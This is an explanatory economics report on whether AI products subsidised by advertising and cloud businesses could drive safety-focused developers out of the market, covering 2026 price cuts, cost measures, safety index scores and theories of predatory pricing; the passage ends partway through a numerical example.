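# Can cross-subsidised AI products drive safety-focused developers out of the market?

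## What would driving out a safety-focused AI developer involve?

A cross-subsidy uses profit from one line of business to cover losses in another. For a century, newspapers used classified advertising to pay for reporting. Several of the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could cross-subsidise on a much bigger scale, because they belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, retail, software or cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). Other developers have little to sell except AI. The worry is that the companies with other income could keep AI prices below cost for years and drive out developers that could not match them, including those that take the most care over the dangers of their own models.

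When a company deliberately sells below cost to remove or discipline a rival, usually so it can charge more later, economists call it predatory pricing. In AI, the product is mostly text. A developer first trains a model, then runs it to answer requests, a step engineers call inference. Developers measure and price the model's use in tokens, small units of text about the size of a short word.

Suppose two firms each spend $2 on the computing that produces a million tokens, and the richer one cuts its price to $1. The other can match that price and lose a dollar on every million tokens, or keep its price and lose customers. If it leaves the market, the survivor can charge $4 and earn back its losses, which economists call recoupment. If a third firm will sell at $2.50, the survivor never earns back its losses, and only customers have benefited from the price war.

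Whether a price is "below cost" also depends on the measure of cost. The $2 of computing is roughly the average variable cost, meaning the costs that change with output, divided by output. Long-run incremental cost adds everything else the firm spent to offer the product, including training the model. If training adds $3 per million tokens, a price of $4 is above average variable cost but below long-run incremental cost.

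A low price can also have an innocent explanation. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the company's AI spending was driving growth in search queries, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A free assistant that brings in searches with advertising may pay for itself even if it loses money on its own.

### Who pays for the AI

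Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Xinhua, $96.3 billion of that came from Google Services, the division built around search and its advertising, and $30.71 billion came from cloud computing, where demand for AI was a large part of the growth. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Meta still made an operating profit of $12.99 billion after a legal settlement that cost it nearly $10 billion (Meta, 2026). Amazon can draw on retail and cloud computing, and Microsoft on software and cloud computing.

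SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and its Grok models, fits the pattern of cross-subsidy less well than people tend to assume when they say that rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service, pay for xAI. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion, which is more than Starlink brought in and about half of the $14.6 billion total given by Boucher (2026) in *SpaceX Q3 2026*. The AI figure combines Grok with computing leases, a coding tool that SpaceX bought, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't show whether Grok covers its own costs. If the reports are right, SpaceX also earns money from a rival it might be expected to want out of the market.

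OpenAI and Anthropic get their money from AI sales and investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Investors' money can substitute for a cross-subsidy, since a start-up can sell at a loss for as long as its shareholders will fund it.

The wealthy parent companies also rely on investors. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, found that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Meta's free cash flow was also negative, at minus $2.12 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

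The two groups therefore differ more in what they can fall back on than in whether they need outside money. Alphabet could halve its AI investment and have plenty of cash again within a quarter or two, while Anthropic has no other business to rely on. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so some of the companies best placed to start a price war would reduce the value of their own shareholdings by doing so.

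### What "safety-focused" can mean

A safety-focused developer is one that has publicly committed to limit, test or delay its models for safety reasons, beyond what the law requires. Developers can be more or less safety-focused, and outsiders have several imperfect ways to judge how much.

Anthropic's legal structure allows it to be cautious at shareholders' expense but doesn't oblige it to be. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders, however, will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded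 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body with no particular focus on AI safety.

Conduct that costs a developer money is better evidence of a focus on safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The refusal shows a willingness to lose customers over a principle, but it is little evidence of how carefully Anthropic builds its models, because the principle concerns how people use them. Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to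 disclose every risk they can think of.

Many developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required tests and safeguards. The best-known comparison of these documents and the practice behind them is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

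The table shows each developer's overall result and main source of money. The winter scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Main source of money | Published safety framework | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI sales, investors | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | AI sales, investors | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
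| Google DeepMind | Advertising, cloud | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | AI sales, investors | No | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Online retail, cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | SpaceX | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund that founded it | No | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | AI sales, investors | No | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

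The numerical scores matter more than the letter grades. OpenAI lost 0.03 points between editions and dropped from a C+ to a C in the institute's grade table, though the accompanying text still gives it a C+. xAI's fall is large enough to be meaningful, but xAI also declined to answer the survey for the first time, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

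The AI Safety Index is a reasonable guide to which developers have written rules and disclosed their practices, but a much weaker guide to which would cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies claim, and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, adds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The reviewers explicitly counted military work against only one company, Anthropic. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores do not certify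 how safely any particular model behaves in use.

Even taken at face value, the scores do not divide neatly by source of funding. Google, which has a published safety framework and one of the richest parent companies in the world, ranks third of nine. Mistral, a French start-up with no such parent, ranks last. The American companies show some pattern, with Anthropic and OpenAI averaging 2.47 against 1.33 for Google, Meta and xAI. But that is only five companies, and Google's score is much closer to Anthropic's than to xAI's. The Index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft, two of the developers best able to fund a price war.

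### Four ways to lose a developer

"Driven out" could mean several things. In the simplest case, the developer runs out of money, its staff leave, and its creditors sell what is left. A company with valuable models and researchers would probably find a buyer first. The buyer would then decide which safety commitments to keep, so a sale to Google would have different consequences from a sale to xAI. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, its founders' votes would make it hard to force a sale on them.

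A developer might also stop training models that compete with the best and instead earn its revenue from smaller models, or from services built around other companies' models. The firm would survive, perhaps profitably, but its safety rules would no longer govern the systems most likely to be dangerous. This kind of retreat counts as exit, as do failure and sale.

The remaining possibility is that the developer survives but weakens its safety commitments, which is easy to miss because its name and mission statement stay the same. Something like this has already happened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic now commits only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges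 even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Competition over capability seems a likelier reason for Anthropic's retreat from its pledge than competition over price. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web, and the company expected them to pass $50 billion by the end of July. Google also backed away from its pledge, even with all of Alphabet's income behind it. Developers would still compete over capability if they all earned comfortable margins.

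### The chain that has to hold

Five things must be true for cross-subsidised products to drive out a safety-focused developer and thereby make the world less safe.

1. Some developers sell AI below cost, on a measure of cost that matters, and keep doing so.
2. The safety-focused rival cannot last. It has to run short of both revenue and willing investors before the richer firm loses patience. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion still on hand at Anthropic, so this could take a while.
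3. No legal remedy arrives in time. A court ruling that comes after the rival has gone is of little use to the rival.
4. The developers that stay are really less safe than the one that leaves.
5. Other companies' safety practices depend on the one that leaves, so that its exit lowers standards beyond its own share of the market.

The fourth link gets less scrutiny than it should. In the Index's risk assessment domain, which covers the testing of models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. Anthropic's lead over Google comes mostly from other domains, above all governance, where it has a B and Google a C-. One reviewer complained that companies market themselves as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. On that view, little would change if Anthropic's customers moved to Google. It would matter more if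 they moved to xAI, which the reviewers faulted for having no evident safety team of any substance.

The fifth link has some early support. Reviewers found that the published frameworks generally let a developer relax its rules when competitors do not apply similar ones, and one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." If a leading developer can weaken other companies' frameworks by relaxing its own, its disappearance might weaken them further. But one reviewer's judgement is weak evidence of causation, and the other companies may have had their own reasons for relaxing their rules.

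The full chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17%. The 70% figure is only illustrative, and the links are unlikely to be equally strong. Fewer links are needed for a developer to survive with weaker safety commitments. The developer doesn't have to run out of money for that to happen. Its managers only have to respond to price pressure by dropping a round of testing or a month's delay before a release.

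## Are AI products sold below cost, and who covers the loss?

Whether developers sell AI below cost depends on what counts as cost. Most of the AI they sold by the token in 2026 probably brought in more than they spent on the computing to run it, but it is much less clear that it also covered the cost of training the models. Where a company includes AI in a search engine or an office suite, outsiders have no separate price to compare with the cost.

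### One service, three measures of cost

The developer in the earlier example spends $2 on computing for every million tokens. Suppose it sells 100 trillion tokens a year, which brings its computing bill to $200 million. It also spends $50 million a year on servers and support staff that it keeps only for this service, and it spent $300 million training the model before launch.

| Measure | What it counts | Cost per million tokens |
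| --- | --- | --- |
| Average variable cost | Computing that rises and falls with use | $2.00 |
| Average avoidable cost | That computing, plus the servers and staff | $2.50 |
| Long-run incremental cost | All of the above, plus training | $5.50 |

A price of $3 covers average avoidable cost (what the firm would have saved by not offering the service that year, divided by the year's sales) but falls well short of long-run incremental cost. If the model sells equally well for a second year, the training bill is spread over twice the output and long-run incremental cost drops to $4, so the answer also depends on how long a model lasts. That may not be long. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, only two months after Opus 5.

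The avoidable cost excludes the $300 million spent on training because closing the service would not recover it. But the firm could have avoided that spending before training began. If a developer trained a model specifically to undercut a rival, and we judge the whole decision from its start, the $300 million counts as avoidable and the average avoidable cost rises to $5.50.

Computing can drop out of the avoidable cost in the same way. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of cloud computing while its customers are free to leave. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the payments due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. A developer with idle reserved chips saves very little by turning a customer away, so even a very low price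 might cover its avoidable cost.

Few chips were idle in 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said the company was getting offers for its computing capacity at a significant premium over what it had paid. When a company in that position serves a customer who pays less, it gives up income from one who would pay more. Economists count that lost income as a cost, although it doesn't appear in the accounts.

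A developer's overall loss is poor evidence on any of these measures. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, using accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. But a growing developer's costs include training future models. Suppose a developer trains a model for $1 billion, and the next year that model brings in $2 billion more than it costs to serve. If the developer spends $5 billion that year on training a successor, it reports a $3 billion loss, even though the model on sale has earned back twice its training cost.

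### The $200 subscription

Most claims about huge AI subsidies concern flat-rate subscriptions. They compare what a subscriber pays with what the same tokens would cost at list price, the per-token rate the developer publishes for software companies. This comparison overstates the subsidy because the list price includes a margin.

Suppose a heavy user on a $200 monthly plan uses $1,000 of tokens at list price in a month. If serving those tokens costs the developer 40% of list price, or $400, it loses $200 on that user. The apparent subsidy, measured at list price, is $800. A typical user on the same plan uses $250 of tokens, which cost $100 to serve, so the developer makes a $100 profit. The plan makes money as long as fewer than a third of its subscribers are heavy users.

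PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites an estimate by Finout, a company that tracks cloud spending, that heavy users of Anthropic's $200 plan can consume $600 to $1,500 of usage a month at list price. If serving that usage costs Anthropic 40% of list price, it would lose $40 to $400 a month on each of these users, compared with $400 to $1,300 if it cost the full list price.

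The 40% is an assumption, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for the true number. According to Sacra, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending, which includes training, was therefore about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and serving customers must have cost less.

List prices can also change without any change in costs. In July, OpenAI cut the list price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% but left its subscription prices the same. For a subscriber whose monthly Luna usage had been worth $100 at list prices, the same usage was now worth $20. The apparent subsidy shrank, although OpenAI's cost of serving that person had not changed.

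Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argued in March 2026 that a developer effectively loses money every time someone sends a complex query. The same article put Anthropic's 2025 margin at about 40%. A company with that margin can lose money on some queries, and probably does on its heaviest subscribers, but it cannot be losing money on most of what it sells.

### The cuts of 2026

Google lowered its subscription prices first. In May it cut its most expensive plan from $250 to $200 a month, and in June it cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99, according to PYMNTS. Meta had just begun testing its own paid plans, at $7.99 to $19.99.

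Quartz (2026) reported that on 9 July Meta began charging businesses for a model for the first time, in a move aimed at software developers. Zuckerberg put its prices at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models, according to the same report. New accounts received $20 in free credits, enough for 4.7 million tokens of output from the model, Muse Spark 1.1. Those tokens are below cost on every measure, but so is any free sample. The sensible comparison is between Meta's cost of serving an account and its revenue from that account over the account's whole life.

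On 30 July OpenAI followed with price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for its mid-range model, Terra, announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). In August Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at a promotional price that runs until 1 January 2027, according to Constellation Research's *The most important LLM benchmark today*. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, and that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' promotional rates.

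The table shows some of the resulting prices per million tokens. The models differ in ability, so a lower price is not necessarily a better deal.

| Model | Input | Output | Main source of the seller's money | Price given by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | AI sales, investors | Sacra |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $2.00 | $12.00 | AI sales, investors | OpenAI |
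| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 | $4.25 | Advertising | Quartz |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, promotional | $0.75 | $3.75 | Advertising, cloud | Constellation Research |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | $0.43 | $0.87 | Hedge fund that founded it | Constellation Research |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | AI sales, investors | OpenAI |

The prices businesses actually pay have also fallen. In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reported that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. That 41% fall reflects both price cuts and customers switching to smaller models, so it overstates how much cheaper any one model became.

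### Falling costs and thinner margins

A price can fall because the product costs less to make, because the seller accepts a smaller margin, or because someone is covering a loss. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated that serving costs fall by a factor of two or three with each generation of models, while some prices had fallen by a factor of four, and concluded that the difference must be subsidy. This only follows if the old prices were close to cost, since a developer with a large margin can cut its price faster than its costs fall and still make money.

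OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, much more than its reported savings would reduce costs. It credited its engineers and its own AI with lowering the cost of serving the model by 20% and making token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if these are separate savings, together they reduce costs by only about 30%. The new output price of $1.20 would therefore cover its cost only if the margin on the old price of $6 was at least 71%.

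That is high but not absurd, and OpenAI may have saved more than it disclosed. *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had secretly found a way to halve its inference costs. In that case, an old margin of 60% would have been enough. OpenAI probably gave up a lot of margin on Luna, and it may or may not have sold it at a loss. Efficiency also doesn't explain the timing very well. The price cut came only three weeks after launch, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American developers, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted.

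A firm can increase its profit by cutting its price. Suppose it sells 100 units at $4 each, and each unit costs it $1. Its profit is $300. If it halves the price and sells 400 units, its profit rises to $400. Something like this may be happening in AI. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that analysts at Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens were increasing total spending. But price cuts don't work for every seller at once. Anthropic estimated that its own price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

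Costs have not fallen steadily either. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, Muppidi described OpenAI's cloud server costs rising faster than its revenue. Producing tokens more cheaply does little to help a developer that has to rent extra chips at short notice during a shortage.

Google has a cost advantage because it runs Gemini on chips of its own design, called TPUs, while most developers buy or rent chips from someone who adds a profit. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and chips account for half of a rival's serving costs. Google, paying only $10,000 per chip, could serve the same model for a third less. It could then charge less than its rival's costs without losing money, and that price could easily be mistaken for a subsidised one.

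Google's advantage is smaller if we count the income it gives up by not renting out its chips. It already rents computing to Anthropic, and it could charge the market rate for the TPUs it uses to run cheap Gemini models. Chip costs also don't easily explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash's price has an expiry date, because those costs will not rise on 2 January. The price seems more likely to be an introductory offer, which sellers can make with or without losing money.

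### Does Meta sell Muse at a loss?

Rolfes made the most specific accusation of below-cost pricing, writing that Meta sells Muse Spark "near or below cost" and can afford to because of its advertising. Rolfes estimated that serving a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens, then compared the midpoint of $7 with each model's output price. Meta charges $4.25, which implies a loss equal to 65% of the price.

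However, Rolfes applied the same cost of $7 per million output tokens to every model, large or small. Ten days after the note came out, OpenAI cut Luna's output price to $1.20. By Rolfes's method, OpenAI would be losing $5.80 on every million tokens Luna generates, which is hard to believe of a company preparing to sell shares to the public. It is much more likely that small models cost far less than $7 to serve. Meta described the first Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*, although version 1.1 may be larger.

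The calculation also omits what customers pay for the tokens a model reads. The sample task in Rolfes's own note has five times as many input tokens as output tokens, so at Meta's prices, each million output tokens would bring in $4.25 for writing and $6.25 for reading, or $10.50 in total. Even with a serving cost of $7 per million output tokens, Meta would lose money only if reading cost it more than 70 cents per million tokens, and Rolfes describes reading as cheap. Discounts for text that a model has already read would lower Meta's income, so including input tokens doesn't prove that Meta makes a profit, but it removes most of the evidence for a loss.

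Meta says its rivals charge too much. Their pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins," Zuckerberg told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Siegler. On Meta's July call, he predicted a "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly", and Meta could already rent out its computing for more than it had paid. If both statements are right, Meta expects to make money from its models. But Zuckerberg had reason to sound optimistic to investors, and he was talking about the business as a whole. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, described the price of Muse Spark only as "competitive". Neither said that the price covered the cost of serving the model, and the service opened too late to affect the quarter's results.

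Rolfes's claim is therefore unproven. Meta's price is probably above average variable cost, though perhaps not by much.

Long-run incremental cost includes only the costs that a product causes. Meta uses large language models to rank posts, choose advertisements and run the assistant in its apps, and it would presumably have trained Muse for those purposes even without paying developers. If so, the training adds nothing to the cost of selling Muse to them. Anthropic has no social media business, so its AI sales have to pay for all of its training. Meta could therefore charge enough to cover every cost of its developer service and still ruin a company with equally good models and equally cheap chips.

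### Whose money it is

Advertising is the most dependable source of money for a long price war, but Meta's investment in data centres now uses all the cash its business generates.

Cloud companies can help a developer less visibly by selling it cheap computing. Axios reported in March that Microsoft supplies OpenAI at below-market rates, and according to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. If Microsoft charged $1.50 for computing worth $2, and OpenAI sold the resulting tokens for $1.75, OpenAI's accounts would show a profit because the loss would be in Microsoft's.

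Venture capital has been abundant. Axios reported that AI start-ups received 90% of venture funding in February 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic alone received 74% of the total. Rolfes thinks that lenders now matter more at the margin, and expects the price war to end when they demand better terms. Investors and lenders want their money back eventually, and they can stop providing it faster than Meta's advertisers are likely to leave Instagram.

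The hedge fund behind DeepSeek has no public shareholders to satisfy, but its trading profits can disappear in a bad year and are unlikely to approach what Google earns from search.

In sales to businesses, companies that depend on investors mostly cut prices more than companies with safer funding. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's average price in Ramp's data fell by 38% to 48 cents per million tokens, and Anthropic's fell by 22% to 90 cents, Roytburg reported. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, described a price war between these two investor-dependent companies. Meta's low price was a selling point for three weeks, until OpenAI undercut it by 72% on output. Even before that cut, OpenAI's Luna had cost less to run than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

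Meta probably didn't start the price war, though it may have pushed OpenAI to cut prices more than it otherwise would have. *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in June, a month before Meta began charging businesses for a model, OpenAI was already considering steep cuts to win business customers back from Anthropic. The pattern in consumer subscriptions is closer to what the cross-subsidy worry predicts, because Google made the cuts there.

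### When the price disappears

Much of the AI that people use has no separate price. Google can put Gemini into Search, its office software, Android and Chrome. Meta has put Muse Spark into its assistant and its glasses, and reported a 60% rise in the assistant's daily users. Even Google's $4.99 plan bundles AI with storage, which Google doubled when it cut the price.

Suppose an office suite sells for $20 a month, and its owner adds an assistant that costs $5 per user to run and raises the price to $22. Measured against the old price, the assistant brings in $2 and loses $3. If competition would otherwise have forced the suite's price down to $17, the assistant brings in $5 and breaks even. Outsiders can't tell which is true unless the company also sells the suite without AI. Either way, a rival selling only an assistant has to win over customers who already have one and feel they paid nothing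 for it.

Meta lets anyone download Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, for free. Each download costs Meta almost nothing, so the price of zero is barely below average variable cost. The loss comes from training the model, and Meta can recover that money only from other sources, if at all.

The companies that run such models for customers do charge for them. Sacra gives the example of Fireworks, an American company that hosts Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A host has to cover the cost of computing but not of training, so it can make an ordinary profit at a price that would ruin a developer that trains its own models. In that case nobody is selling inference below cost, and predatory pricing would be hard to prove under competition law.

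Hosts' prices are also evidence of what it costs to serve a model. Several independent companies can run the same downloaded model, and they have less reason than Meta to sell it at a loss, although some could cover losses with venture capital. If hosts can sell Muse Spark Open profitably at about $4.25 per million output tokens, Meta probably does not need advertising revenue to cover the cost of serving Muse at that price.

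## When can a richer firm outlast an equally efficient rival?

A company that sells AI at a loss won't necessarily drive out a rival with equally good models and equal costs. For decades, many economists thought the rival would usually survive and that a price war would waste the richer company's money. By 2000, *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, described a consensus that predatory pricing can be rational. But it is rational only under certain conditions, and the AI industry meets some of them much better than others.

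### The case against price wars

In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) studied the trial record of the 1911 case against John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which most people regarded as the classic predator. McGee concluded that Standard had built its monopoly by buying rivals and that a price war would have been a worse way to do it.

A company that forces a price below cost has to serve the customers it attracts, so it sells more than its rivals and loses more. Standard Oil often had 75% of the market. With equal costs, it would have lost about three times as much as all its competitors combined. The competitors could also have shut their refineries for a while and left Standard with all the loss-making sales. Even if they had gone bankrupt, somebody could have bought the refineries cheaply and reopened them once prices rose.

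Sceptics add that investors should be willing to fund an efficient victim, since it will be profitable again when the price war ends. If the victim leaves anyway, the survivor's high prices will attract new competitors. Easterbrook (1984) was confident enough that markets would correct themselves in this way to argue that courts should err on the side of punishing too little conduct.

Some of these arguments apply less well to AI than to oil. A refinery can stand idle for a year, but a model loses much of its commercial value within months, and a developer that stopped work would probably lose its researchers. Competition authorities might also stop a large company from buying its rivals, which McGee considered cheaper than fighting them. On the other hand, researchers who leave a failed developer can start another. McGee noticed that a would-be monopolist in oil faced the same problem, because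 skilled managers could be harder to replace than refineries, and it had to hire them or pay them to stay away.

McGee also assumed that the predator was the larger seller. Meta sells a great deal of advertising but is new to selling models to businesses, so its losses on models start small. They grow only as customers switch to Meta, which is also when its rivals begin to lose sales.

### When the losses pay off

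Suppose a price war costs the richer company $5 billion a year for two years. If the rival leaves, the company earns an extra $2 billion a year from the third year onwards, compared with what it would have earned if the rival had stayed. Money that arrives later is worth less, so we discount it at 10% a year: $1.10 next year counts as $1 today. With each sum arriving at the end of its year, the losses have a present value of $8.7 billion:

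5/1.1 + 5/1.1² = 8.7

If the extra profit lasts forever, it is worth $20 billion at the end of the second year, or $16.5 billion today. The price war then pays only if it has at least a 53% chance of success (8.7 divided by 16.5). The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| What happens if the rival leaves | Present value of losses | Present value of extra profit | Chance of success needed |
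| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra profit lasts forever | $8.7bn | $16.5bn | 53% |
| Extra profit lasts forever, discounted at 15% | $8.1bn | $10.1bn | 81% |
| Another survivor takes half of the extra profit | $8.7bn | $8.3bn | Cannot pay |
| New entry ends the extra profit after five years | $8.7bn | $6.3bn | Cannot pay |

If new competitors arrive after five years, the company loses money even if its rival is certain to leave. At a 10% discount rate, it would need almost eight years without new competition to break even. Driving the rival out is therefore not enough to make a profit, and theories that answer the sceptics must explain why investors would abandon an efficient company, why newcomers would stay away, or both.

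### Why investors give up

The oldest answer is that the richer company can hold out longer in a price war. Lester Telser analysed this "long purse" argument in 1966. Its weakness is that investors can give an efficient rival enough cash to survive, and a richer company that expects this has no reason to start a price war.

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) explained why investors might withhold funding in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million a year for two years. It takes in $30 million in a good year and $6 million in a bad one, both equally likely, and only its managers know which kind of year it had. If investors promise both years' funding in advance, the managers can report a bad year every time, hand over $6 million, and keep the other $24 million whenever the year was good. The investors would lose $4 million a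 year, so they would refuse.

The investors can do better by promising to fund the second year only if the managers hand over $18 million after the first. After a good year the managers will pay, because a second year is worth $12 million to them on average. The investors now break even, but the company closes after a bad first year, so a richer rival can force it to close by cutting prices until the first year is bad.

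A richer firm can outlast an equally efficient rival even if everyone knows that a price war is under way. If the rival's investors excused bad years during price wars, its managers could blame every bad year on a price war. The investors can soften their threat to withdraw funding after bad years, which makes predation less tempting, but then the managers have more freedom to waste or hide money.

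A leading AI developer can't easily hide billions of dollars of revenue from its auditors, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether it spent its research money well. If it starts losing customers, its investors may not know whether the cause is a rival's subsidy or a disappointing model, and they would be right to stop funding a company that kept producing disappointing models.

Bolton and colleagues illustrate the theory with cable television in Sacramento, California. A newcomer with $6 million of outside money built a network that could reach 5,000 homes, and planned to expand across a market of 400,000. The incumbent cut its prices in that district, to as little as $1 a month, and offered free colour televisions to people who had signed up with the newcomer. The newcomer needed 25–30% of the homes to break even but got only 170, about 3%. It stopped connecting new customers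 after eight months. In an internal memo, the incumbent discussed sending a message to the newcomer's bankers.

The incumbent spent about $1 million on this campaign and, by its own estimate, avoided losing $16.5 million a year to competition. The newcomer sued, and the case settled for $12 million. On the incumbent's estimate, it would have recovered both sums in under a year. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the price cuts caused the newcomer to leave.

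McGee's point that the larger seller loses more from a price cut didn't matter in Sacramento, because the incumbent cut its prices in a district with only about 1% of the market's homes. An AI company with one public price list for the whole world would find it harder to target price cuts this narrowly, though it could offer private discounts to a rival's largest customers.

### Frightening off the next rival

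A price war can also be profitable if it discourages other rivals. Suppose a company sells in ten countries and faces a different potential rival in each. Fighting a rival costs $1 billion more than tolerating it, and keeping a country free of rivals is worth only $500 million, so fighting over one country alone loses money. But if one fight keeps rivals out of the other nine countries, the company gains $4.5 billion there.

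Reinhard Selten found a problem with this reasoning in 1978. In the tenth country, the company has nobody left to frighten, so it won't fight. The rival in the ninth country can work this out, and knows that the company won't fight there either, because a fight would frighten nobody in the tenth. The same logic applies to each earlier country, so the company never fights.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the result changes if rivals think there is a small chance that the company is the type that always fights. Even a company that would prefer not to fight then has a reason to fight early on, to keep rivals guessing. An AI developer's failure could similarly deter investors from funding the next one, even if they misread the cause and conclude that selling models is a bad business.

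Bolton and colleagues would nevertheless accept reputation in a legal case only as a supplement to another theory of predation. They worried that a reputation for irrational toughness was too easy to allege and too hard to prove.

### Keeping a rival small

*A Simple Theory of Predation* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2010) doesn't rely on anyone being uncertain. A company with large fixed costs needs a certain number of customers to survive, so a competitor can drive it out of the market by winning just enough customers to keep it below that number.

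Suppose two customers buy one after the other. An established company can serve each of them for $10. A newcomer has to spend $16 to enter the market, but can then serve both customers at no further cost. The newcomer is more efficient only if it wins both customers, because it then serves them for a total of $16 instead of $20.

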